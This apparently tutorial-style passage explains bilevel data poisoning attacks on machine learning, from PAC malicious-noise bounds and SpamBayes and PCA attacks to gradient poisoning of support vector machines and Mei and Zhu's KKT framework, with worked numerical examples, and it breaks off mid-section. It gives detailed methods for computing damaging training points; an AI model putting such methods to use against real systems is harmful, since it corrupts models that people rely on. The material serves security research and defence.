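# Bilevel Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models, from Support Vector Machines to Graph Neural Networks

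## The attack as two nested optimisation problems

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes examples in a machine learning system's training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. In a bilevel poisoning attack, the attacker works out which model the victim's training would produce from each candidate data set, and chooses the data set whose model does the most harm. The name comes from bilevel optimisation, the study of optimisation problems that contain a second optimisation problem. Researchers first attacked support vector machines, a kind of classifier, in this way in 2012, and later applied the idea to neural networks and graphs.

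Poisoning is possible because many services train their models on data from people they do not control. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. PDFRate let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a dishonest user could feed it wrong labels over time.

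### Training, validation and evasion

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input (such as the word counts of an email or the pixels of an image) into a prediction. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical predictions, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training is a search for the parameters that give the smallest total loss over the training examples, often with an added penalty on large parameters, called regularisation.

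A model can fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones, so practitioners hold back some labelled examples, called the validation set, and measure the loss on those. An attacker uses the poisoned model's loss on a clean validation set to estimate the damage on unseen inputs.

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and changes the input to a finished model. A spammer who rewrites one message until the filter lets it through is evading the filter. A spammer who plants misleading messages in next month's training data is poisoning it. In the mathematics of evasion the parameters are constants, whereas in poisoning they depend on what the attacker does, and most of the trouble in this subject comes from that dependence. (Backdoor attacks do a little of both: the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into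 a test input.)

### The general problem

Write D for the training data, θ for the parameters and L(D, θ) for the training loss. The inner problem is the victim's training:

θ*(D) = the θ that minimises L(D, θ)

The attacker has an objective A, which is large when the trained model suits the attacker, and a feasible set Φ, which contains every data set within the attacker's reach. The outer problem is then:

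maximise A(D, θ*(D)) over all D in Φ

The attacker has to train a model to evaluate A even once. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the same problem, apart from the sign, in roughly this generality. Their attacker minimises the sum of a risk, such as the distance between the learned parameters and those the attacker wants, and an effort, which grows with the size of the changes.

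The choice of A determines the attacker's goal. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the loss on a validation set that resembles the data the model will be used on. For a targeted attack, A is the loss on a few chosen inputs. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers both cases with one formula in which only the target set differs. An attacker may also want the model to give a particular wrong answer. For this case, Muñoz-González and colleagues give the validation examples the labels the attacker wants and set A to minus the loss on them. If most of those labels remain the true ones, the model keeps working for other users.

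The feasible set Φ defines which changes the attacker may make. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026), the attacker adds a fixed number of points, with labels chosen in advance and features anywhere between 0 and 1. In a test case from *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022), the attacker instead alters the features of existing examples, adding small noise to 9,000 of 45,000 training images of handwritten digits and evaluating the result on 15,000 others. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes only the numerical responses, within a total budget. Mei and Zhu express a budget as a count, allowing D to differ from the original data in at most B items.

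Class labels are harder to optimise with gradients because a label is either flipped or not, and cannot change by a small amount. The same difficulty arises when D is a graph and the attacker adds or deletes edges.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The formula does not specify how the attacker could know L or the rest of the training data. Security researchers address this with a threat model, and the one commonly used for poisoning describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

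Muñoz-González and colleagues classify the attacker's goal by the kind of harm intended. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, typically by raising its error rate. An integrity attack lets particular malicious inputs through without disrupting normal operation.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but many experiments assume it because it gives an upper bound on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge builds a surrogate model, collecting similar data if the victim's data are secret and guessing the algorithm if that is secret. The attacker then solves the nested problem for the surrogate and hopes that the poison transfers, meaning that it also harms the real victim. *Wild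 Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, reports that most poisoning attacks without full access to the victim had worked this way. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) attributes successful transfer mainly to how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the surrogate is.

The attacker's capability includes both the set Φ and the point at which the attacker enters the training process. Cinà and colleagues consider victims who train a model from scratch on outside data, victims who only adjust a finished model on such data (fine-tuning), and victims who hand all training to an outside firm. A dishonest firm would have little reason to mount an indiscriminate attack, because the customer would check the accuracy of the delivered model and reject it.

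The share of the data that the attacker controls matters just as much. Some attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker can alter a large part of the training set, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues consider very demanding when the data come from many independent people.

### One parameter, worked by hand

Suppose a learner predicts y = wx and fits its single parameter w by least squares. The clean training points, written as (x, y), are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the validation point is (1, 1). Without an attack, the learner finds w = 1 and the validation loss is 0.

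Now the attacker adds one point, (1, y), and may choose y. The training loss becomes

L = (1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + (y − w)²

and its minimum lies at w = (5 + y)/6. With y = −3 the learner arrives at w = 1/3. Its prediction at the validation point falls from 1 to 1/3, and the validation loss rises from 0 to (2/3)², or about 0.44.

The validation loss is ((1 − y)/6)², which grows without limit as y falls. The attacker's best choice is therefore the lowest y that Φ permits, and without a bound the problem has no solution. This is partly why every statement of a poisoning attack includes budgets and bounds, though the attacker also wants to avoid detection.

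The position of the point behaves differently. Fix y = −3 and let the attacker choose x as well. Least squares now gives w = (5 − 3x)/(5 + x²), with these results:

| x of the added point | learned w | validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.12 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 4.46 | −0.34 | 1.79 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 1.53 |
| 100 | −0.03 | 1.06 |

The attack does the most damage at x ≈ 4.46. A point further out has more influence on the fit, but it pulls the fit towards the line through the origin and (x, −3), whose slope, −3/x, approaches zero as x grows. At x = 100 the added point determines the fit almost completely, and the fitted line is nearly flat. An attacker who picked the most extreme available point would therefore do less damage than one who had worked out the learner's response.

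The same example illustrates transfer. Suppose the attacker cannot see the victim's data and works from surrogate points (1, 1) and (3, 3). The best x for the surrogate is about 7.93. Adding the point (7.93, −3) to the victim's real training set gives w ≈ −0.28 and a validation loss of 1.63, compared with 1.79 for an attacker with perfect knowledge. Transfer is easy here because the surrogate and victim are the same kind of model and their clean data follow the same rule, y = x.

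### The gradient of the damage

With one parameter and one poison point the attacker can plot the loss and read off the maximum. With thousands of each, the attacker needs a direction in which to move the data, and that direction is the hypergradient: the derivative of A with respect to D, with the retraining of the model taken into account. By the chain rule it has two parts:

dA/dD = ∂A/∂D + (dθ*/dD)ᵀ ∂A/∂θ

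The term ∂A/∂D covers any direct effect of the data on the objective and is zero when A is the loss on a separate validation set. The factor ∂A/∂θ is an ordinary gradient, the kind that training programs compute. The derivative dθ*/dD, the change in the learned parameters per unit of change in the data, is hard to compute because θ* is the solution to an optimisation problem and usually has no explicit formula.

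Implicit differentiation obtains it from the condition that holds at the end of training. At a minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero, so ∂L/∂θ = 0 at θ*(D). The condition continues to hold as D changes and θ* follows, so its derivative with respect to D is zero too:

∂²L/∂θ∂D + H · dθ*/dD = 0, where H = ∂²L/∂θ²

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If it has an inverse, then

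dθ*/dD = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂D

In the example with the added point at x = 1, the first derivative of L with respect to w is 12w − 10 − 2y, so H = 12 and ∂²L/∂w∂y = −2. The formula then gives dw/dy = 2/12 = 1/6, which agrees with w = (5 + y)/6. The minus sign in the formula is easy to lose, and *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula without it. An attacker who omitted it here would get −1/6 and repair the model by raising y instead of lowering it.

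At y = −3 the full hypergradient with respect to y is −2(1 − w) · 1/6, or about −0.22. For x it is about +0.81, so from (1, −3) the attacker gains more by moving the point to the right than by lowering it further. At y = 1, where the added point agrees with the clean data, the validation loss is at its minimum and the hypergradient is zero in both directions, so a gradient attack has to start from a different point.

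The other method is unrolling, which treats training as a finite sequence of update steps and differentiates through them. Three steps of gradient descent on the example, with step size 0.05 and a fixed starting value, already give dw/dy = 0.156, close to 1/6. Implicit differentiation requires that training has reached its optimum and that H is invertible. For a model with p parameters, the time to compute and invert H also grows with p³ and the memory with p², as Muñoz-González and colleagues note. Unrolling needs neither an optimum nor an invertible H, but it has to follow the whole course of training.

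### Why the problem is hard

Following the hypergradient increases the loss but may not lead to the global maximum. In the example with y = −3, an attacker who starts at x = 1 and follows the gradient in small steps ends at 4.46, with a loss of 1.79. Starting from x = −1, the attacker ends at −1.12, with a loss of only 0.11. From any start below −3, the point keeps moving left indefinitely as the loss rises slowly towards 1. The outer problem is therefore non-convex, with separate peaks of very different heights, even though the inner problem is a parabola in one variable.

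Costa and colleagues meet the same obstacle in logistic regression, a standard method for classification into two groups. Regularisation gives their inner problem exactly one solution, so they can replace training with its optimality condition and obtain an ordinary single-level problem. This problem is still non-convex because the unknown features of the poison points are multiplied by the unknown model coefficients. On eight data sets, attacks found by local optimisation lowered predictive performance in most cases. The new formulation gave the solver much tighter upper bounds on what any attack could achieve, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

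Complexity theory suggests that better algorithms will not remove the difficulty in general. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for all of them would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) shows that even when both levels are linear and the outer player controls a single number between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether that player can reach a given value. Linear bilevel problems become tractable when the number of inner variables is fixed, so when the learner is large, making the attack smaller does not guarantee an easier problem. For polynomial objectives, *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger hardness result, placing the general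 problem one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes.

These theorems concern bilevel problems in general, but *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that at least one form of poisoning is hard too. The attacker may only flip labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. The attack succeeds if some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the chosen test point the desired class. Deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete. The proof turns any graph into a data set, with a training point for each vertex and each edge, so that a small set of flips exists exactly when a small set of vertices touches every edge. Deciding whether such a set of vertices exists is a classic hard problem.

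This kind of hardness protects the victim less than it may seem to, because it concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, and an attacker can settle for a good local optimum. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, flipping two labels among thousands was enough to make the model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. A defender who wants to guarantee a limit on the damage from any attack does need the true maximum.

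Another difficulty is that the notation θ*(D) assumes training has a unique solution. Suppose every input in the example has a second feature with its own parameter v, and that feature is 0 at all training points, including the poison. The training loss then does not depend on v, so every value of v is optimal. If the second feature is 1 at the validation point, the validation loss with the poison (1, −3) in place and w = 1/3 is (2/3 − v)². At v = 2/3 this loss is 0 and the poison has no effect, while at v = −1 it is 2.78. The outer problem does not determine which of these losses the attacker should expect.

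*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes two conventions for ties between equally good inner solutions. In the optimistic version, the inner player picks the solution that best suits the outer player. For poisoning, this means the learner arrives at the model most useful to the attacker. In the pessimistic version, the learner arrives at the least useful model, and the attacker maximises the damage in that worst case. The optimistic version is easier to handle because, under suitable conditions, it reduces to a single-level problem, while the pessimistic version in effect adds a third level.

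The pessimistic version can also have no solution. In an example from *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025), the outer player chooses x to minimise x² + y², and the inner player chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The inner player picks y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive, and every y is equally good when x = 0. The optimistic solution is x = 0, where the outer objective is 0. Under the pessimistic rule, the objective is 1 at x = 0 but close to 0 when x is slightly negative, so the outer player can always improve on a negative x by moving it closer to zero, and no choice of x is optimal.

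Regularisation often removes the ambiguity. In the example above, a small penalty on v² makes v = 0 the only optimum. The problem is more serious for neural networks, which commonly have more parameters than training examples and a whole surface of parameter settings with equal loss. The Hessian then has no inverse, so the implicit formula does not determine dθ*/dD. Vicol and colleagues argue that neither convention describes what the usual algorithms find in this case. The outcome depends on how the hypergradient is approximated and on whether the inner training restarts from scratch after every outer step or continues from its last position. In the example, gradient descent from v = 0 leaves v at 0 because the data produce no gradient in v. An attacker of a neural network therefore has to predict the victim's training procedure, including its starting point, as well as the loss it minimises.

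## From malicious noise to the first gradient attack on support vector machines, 1993 to 2012

Theorists studied corrupted training data long before anyone computed an attack on a particular system. They used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this model, the learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from some source. With high probability, it must produce a rule whose error on further examples from that source is below a chosen level ε. In 1985 Valiant added an adversary. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability η that the adversary supplies it, and the adversary may supply anything.

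### What learning theory bounded

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how large η can be before learning becomes impossible. For almost any class of rules, they proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

η < ε/(1 + ε)

A learner that has to be 90% accurate can therefore tolerate at most about 9% corrupted examples, however much data or computing power it has.

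The proof uses two candidate rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Both classify a point v as positive, but the first classifies u as positive and w as negative, and the second does the opposite. If the first rule is true, genuine positive examples are v with probability 1 − ε and u with probability ε, and the adversary supplies w as a positive example at every opportunity. The learner then sees u with probability (1 − η)ε and w with probability η. If the second rule is true, u and w swap roles. The two streams of examples are identical when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 10%, the learner sees v about 82% of the time and u and w about 9% each under either rule. The adversary treats negative examples in the same way, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least ε.

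Random label errors do far less harm than malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes label noise as benign when each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Many efficient learning algorithms can tolerate this noise after some modification, even when the flip rate is well above the limit for malicious noise.

Later work established how many examples a learner needs when the noise rate η is close to the limit of ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number is on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the gap between η and the limit, and d measures the richness of the class of rules. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the first term. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) studies a stronger adversary, which sees the whole sample before choosing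 which examples to replace and so can remove the most informative ones. Against this adversary, a learner that outputs a fixed rule cannot guarantee an error below about 2η, roughly twice the bound for malicious noise.

These theorems limit what the best possible learner can guarantee on the worst possible source of data, but an attacker usually attacks one ordinary learner with an existing data set. The theorems did not show how to choose which points to add, or how much worse than the bound a standard algorithm might do.

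### Attacks built by hand

The first poisoning attacks on working systems came from studying one algorithm closely and finding its weak point. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives every word w a raw spam score,

P(w) = s / (s + h)

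where s is the fraction of the spam messages in the training set that contain w, and h is the same fraction for the legitimate messages. It smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a score for the whole message. By default, messages above 0.9 are spam, those up to 0.15 are legitimate, and the rest are "unsure".

The attacker sends messages full of words that occur in ordinary mail. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. The word's raw score is 0. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises the score to 0.83, which makes later legitimate messages that use it look more like spam.

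Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a corpus built from the email of the energy company Enron. One version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the 10,000 training messages, this version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because each attack message was very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

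In a second, targeted version, the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the message's words and sent 300 attack emails changed its classification in 60% of trials.

Nelson and colleagues also wrote down the problem that both versions solve. The attacker chooses a message to maximise the expected spam score that the filter, after training on that message, gives the next legitimate email. This problem is already nested, because the attacker's objective depends on the retrained filter. It is easy to solve because SpamBayes trains by counting. Adding one word to the attack does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker can therefore find the best attack without a gradient, by including every word that might appear in the victim's mail.

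Their most successful defence also simulated training. It trained small filters with and without each incoming message and rejected the message if including it reduced accuracy too much. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, which makes the filter misclassify a future message that the defender does not yet have.

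Attacks on anomaly detectors used geometry instead of word counts. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that monitors traffic on all the links of a backbone network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the data vary most, and treats variation along four such directions as normal. An attacker who plans to flood one route adds irregular traffic to it during the week before. This makes traffic on the route vary more, so the directions PCA finds shift towards it and part of the later flood passes as normal variation.

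On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean traffic. Adding 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more principal components did not help. As a defence, *Antidote* (2009), by the same group, replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

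Kloft and Laskov (2010) took the theory of the attacker further in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector flags whatever lies too far from the centre of past data, and the centre moves as new data arrive. They derived the optimal way to move it towards a chosen target and proved bounds on the attacker's progress. The attack works without restrictions, but there can be a strict upper bound on how far the centre moves if the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic or the operator limits the rate of false alarms. Experiments on real web traffic agreed closely with the bounds.

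Each of these attacks depended on a simple training rule, such as counting words or taking an average. Training a support vector machine instead means solving an optimisation problem, in which moving one training point can change the influence of many others.

The mathematics needed to formulate a poisoning attack already existed outside security research. In 2008 Kristin Bennett and colleagues described the tuning of a support vector machine as a bilevel program. The outer problem is to choose the settings, such as regularisation strength, that give the lowest validation error, and the inner problem is to train the machine with those settings. A poisoning attack has the same structure, but the attacker chooses training data instead of settings and tries to raise the validation error.

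### The support vector machine and its three groups of points

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) described poisoning as optimising a performance measure on the condition that the machine stays at its training optimum. They did not use the word "bilevel" or cite that line of work, but this is the nested problem that Mei and Zhu later stated for learners in general.

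A support vector machine separates two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. In its simplest form it computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the sign of f(x). Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side with f at least 1 in size, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The constant C sets how much weight reducing this loss gets compared with keeping w small.

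At the optimum, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C, and the weights of the two classes balance, so Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. Write gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1 for the amount by which point i clears its margin. The optimality conditions then sort the training points into three groups:

| Group | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| reserve points | g > 0 | α = 0 |
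| margin support vectors | g = 0 | 0 < α < C |
| error support vectors | g < 0 | α = C |

Reserve points do not affect the solution. Error support vectors have the maximum weight, and the weights of margin support vectors adjust so that the solution stays optimal.

### How the solution responds to one point

The attacker adds one point x_c with a fixed label y_c and wants to maximise the total hinge loss on a clean validation set:

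L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, −gₖ)

where k runs over the validation points. The attacker needs to know how every gₖ changes when x_c moves slightly and the machine retrains.

Biggio and colleagues took the key step from a 2001 method by Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio for updating a support vector machine one example at a time, without retraining it from scratch. If x_c moves little enough, no training point changes group, so reserve points keep weight 0 and error support vectors keep weight C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset b can change, and they must change so that the margin support vectors stay exactly on the margin.

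Let Q be the matrix with entries Q_ij = yᵢ yⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ), and let the subscript s stand for the margin support vectors. Two conditions hold before and after the move. For each margin support vector i, Σⱼ Q_ij αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1 = 0, and over all training points Σⱼ yⱼ αⱼ = 0. Differentiating both with respect to one feature of x_c gives

Q_ss dα_s + y_s db + α_c dQ_sc = 0

y_sᵀ dα_s = 0

The term dQ_sc comes directly from the position of the points, and the unknowns are dα_s and db. This is a linear system with one equation for each margin support vector and one more for the balance of the classes. Its solution is

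db = −(α_c/ζ) υᵀ dQ_sc

dα_s = −(α_c/ζ) (ζ Q_ss⁻¹ − υυᵀ) dQ_sc

with υ = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_sᵀ υ. The hypergradient follows by the chain rule:

dL = −Σ (Q_ks dα_s + yₖ db + α_c dQ_kc), over validation points with gₖ < 0

This is implicit differentiation, specialised to one learner. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as there are margin support vectors, which is usually far fewer than the number of training points. The formulas treat α_c as constant, and this is correct as long as the poison point is an error support vector with α_c = C. (The final formula printed in the paper leaves out the minus sign and sums over all validation points. An attacker who followed it literally would reduce the loss.)

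A small example shows how the gradient is computed. Let C = 1, with clean positive points at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a clean negative point at (−2, 0). The attacker adds a point at (p, 0), labelled negative, and wants the machine to misclassify a positive validation point at (0.2, 0). At p = 0, the two positive points are margin support vectors with weight ½ each, the poison point is an error support vector, and the clean negative point is in reserve. The linear system gives dα_s = 0 and db = 1. The validation point's margin therefore increases at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and dL/dp = −0.8. To increase the loss, the attacker should move the point left, away from the positive points.

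| p | group of the poison point | f at the validation point | hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no poison | – | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | error | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0 | error | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 | error | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| −0.41 | error, about to change | −0.13 | 1.13 |
| −1 | margin | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −3 | reserve | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The loss peaks at p = 1 − √2, where the poison point changes group. As the point moves further left, it looks more like an ordinary negative example, and once it is behind the clean negative point it has no influence. It also has no influence at p = 1, although it is badly mislabelled there, because the three clean points are then all margin support vectors and together determine w and b. An attacker who started at p = 1 or p = −3 would find a gradient of zero, so the attack would not move the point.

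### The algorithm and its extension to kernels

The attack starts by copying a point from the attacked class and giving the copy the other class's label. It then repeats three steps: retrain the machine with the current poison point, compute the gradient, and move the point a small fixed distance along the gradient. Each retraining takes little compute because it uses the incremental method. The attack stops when the validation loss hardly changes. Biggio and colleagues kept the step small and fixed because a larger one could push training points from one group to another, and the largest safe step is hard to calculate in advance. They warn that a starting point too close to the edge of its new class may become a reserve point, which halts the attack, as at p = −3 above.

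Support vector machines can also learn curved boundaries by replacing the product xᵢ·xⱼ with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points and corresponds to a product in a larger feature space. In the derivation, x_c appears only through the entries of Q, so the attacker only needs to substitute the kernel's derivative. For the linear kernel, this derivative is xᵢ. For the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance, it is proportional to K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c), so distant points barely contribute.

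The extension was useful in practice because Biggio and colleagues moved the input itself. Earlier attacks on kernel methods found a harmful point in the larger feature space, but the attacker had no practical way to find an input that mapped to it.

They first tested the method on two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, with 25 training points per class, where they could compute the loss for every possible position of the poison point. With the Gaussian kernel, the attack reached a good local maximum of the loss, which also happened to give the highest classification error in the region. With the linear kernel, the loss had no upper limit, and the attack moved the poison point to the corner of the box they had drawn around the data.

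### One point among a hundred

The main experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A linear support vector machine with C = 1 learned to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The training set had 100 images, the attacker's validation set had 500 others, and the test set used to measure the damage had about 2,000 per digit.

In the runs shown, optimising one poison point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from a real image with the wrong label, so the lower figures are the error after one random label flip, and the rise is due to the gradient steps alone. These steps also made the images look more like the digits they were labelled as, much as the point in the small case moved towards the negative side. A 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant of its lower stroke, a 9 labelled as an 8 grew a rounder base,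 and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise.

One poisoned point in 101 is about 1% of the data. Kearns and Li proved that a learner which nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough sample keeps its error below ε whenever the malicious noise rate η is less than ε/4, so 1% malicious noise need not push such a learner's error much above 4%. The support vector machine did far worse because it was trained on only 100 images with 784 features each, and because the hinge loss gives a badly misplaced point more influence than a simple count of mistakes would.

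The 15–20% error also comes from the best of five attempts, each from a different starting image. Biggio and colleagues then added poison points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over random training sets. The error rose steadily with the number of points, but the attacker needed 4–6% of the training set to reach 15–20%, and results varied widely between runs.

### What the attack assumed

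Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and did not test whether poison points computed on a surrogate model also work against the target. Their derivation covers only two classes and optimises one poison point at a time. To add several points, they optimised each in turn and then kept it fixed, which may not give the best combination. Even for a single point, gradient ascent finds only a local maximum.

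"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" describes its assumption that the attacker controls the label as an important practical limitation. The SpamBayes attack did not need this control, since its messages really were spam and the victim labelled them correctly. The digit attack needs someone to label a picture of a 7 as a 1, which a careful human annotator would refuse to do.

Two other papers study attackers who control only the labels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, proposed a correction to the kernel matrix that makes the SVM more robust to manipulated labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, searched for the most damaging set of label flips within a budget and significantly degraded the classifier.

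For digit images, the features are the pixels, so the attacker can turn the optimised point directly back into an image. A spam filter or malware detector computes its features from a message or file, often through steps that have no smooth inverse. An attacker may therefore know the ideal feature values but be unable to write an email that has them, a problem Biggio and colleagues left open.

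## A general framework for convex learners, 2013 to 2018

The 2012 attack depended on a detailed analysis of how a support vector machine changes when one training point moves, so attacking logistic regression or least squares required a new derivation. In 2015, Mei and Zhu published one method for all learners whose training is a well-behaved convex problem, meaning that the loss is bowl-shaped and any local minimum is also a global one. They developed it from machine teaching, a field in which the person who designs the training data usually has good intentions.

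### Teaching a learner a chosen model

A machine teacher knows which model the learner should end up with and looks for the best training set to produce it. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) calls this an inverse problem to machine learning because it works back from the model to the data.

A teacher may need very few examples. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, consider a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It needs about a thousand labelled points if they are random. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two points, one just below it and one just above.

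The teacher also has to know the learning algorithm. Suppose the target is y = 2x. If the learner fits y = wx by least squares, the single example (1, 2) is enough. Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² to the loss, which pulls w towards zero. With λ = 1, the example (1, 2) produces w = 1, and the teacher has to show (1, 4), a point well off the target line, to produce w = 2. A teacher who does not know λ cannot teach the target exactly with any finite training set.

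An approximate model of the learner can still be useful. Zhu reports an experiment on human students that used a simple model of human memory as the learning algorithm. People trained on the examples computed with this model classified 72.5% of test items correctly, compared with 69.8% for people trained on random examples. An attacker with a surrogate model also has only an approximation of the learner.

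A poisoning attack is a form of machine teaching in which the teacher has a harmful target and the victim does not expect any teaching. Zhu worked out machine teaching for Bayesian learners in 2013, but only for a narrow family of probability models. Mei and Zhu's bilevel formulation extended it to many commonly used learners.

### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

In Mei and Zhu's two classification experiments, the attacker has a target weight vector w° in mind and may change any feature of any training example. The outer objective, the sum of risk and effort, is

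½‖w − w°‖² + (c/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where X₀ holds the original features, X holds the altered ones, and the second term adds up the squares of all the changes. The constant c sets how much a change to the data costs relative to missing the target.

The inner problem minimises L(D, θ), possibly subject to constraints gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0. Its solution satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general form of the rule that the gradient is zero at a minimum:

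∂L/∂θ + Σ λᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂θ = 0

λᵢ gᵢ(θ) = 0, gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0

Each multiplier λᵢ measures how quickly the minimum loss would fall if constraint i were relaxed. If the constraint has slack, its multiplier is zero. For a convex learner that meets a technical regularity condition, parameters satisfy the KKT conditions exactly when they minimise the loss. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with the KKT conditions without changing the overall problem. For a non-convex learner, saddle points and poor local minima also satisfy the KKT conditions, so the replacement changes the problem.

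To get a gradient, the attacker collects the equations into one system F(D, θ, λ) = 0. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ and λ. The implicit function theorem guarantees that, if J is invertible, θ and λ are smooth functions of the data near the current D, with

d(θ, λ)/dD = −J⁻¹ · ∂F/∂D

The rows for θ give the attacker dθ*/dD. Without constraints, J is the Hessian H, and the result is the implicit formula from the first section. With constraints, J can be singular even for a convex learner. If a constraint holds with equality and its multiplier is zero, the corresponding row of J is all zeros. In a support vector machine, this happens when a point passes from one group to another, as the poison point did at the peak of the loss in the earlier example.

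As in the 2012 attack, the attacker then alternates between gradient steps and retraining, and moves any out-of-range values back into the feasible set. Mei and Zhu proved in a longer technical report that the attack problem is convex for the support vector machine, so the result is a global optimum, which is not guaranteed for other learners.

Like other gradient methods, this one does not cover label flips. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) takes a different approach to a family of NP-hard attack problems. It expresses the attack as maximising a function with diminishing returns, for which a greedy algorithm has a guaranteed bound on how far its solution can be from the optimum.

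### Hiding a lake's warming trend

For linear regression, the attack can be solved by hand. Mei and Zhu used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the 101 points has a slope of about −0.1 days per year, or about ten fewer days of ice over the century. The attacker wants to hide this trend by raising the slope to zero and can add any amount δᵢ to the figure for year i. The risk is zero if the attacker succeeds and infinite otherwise, so the attacker has to reach the goal with the least effort.

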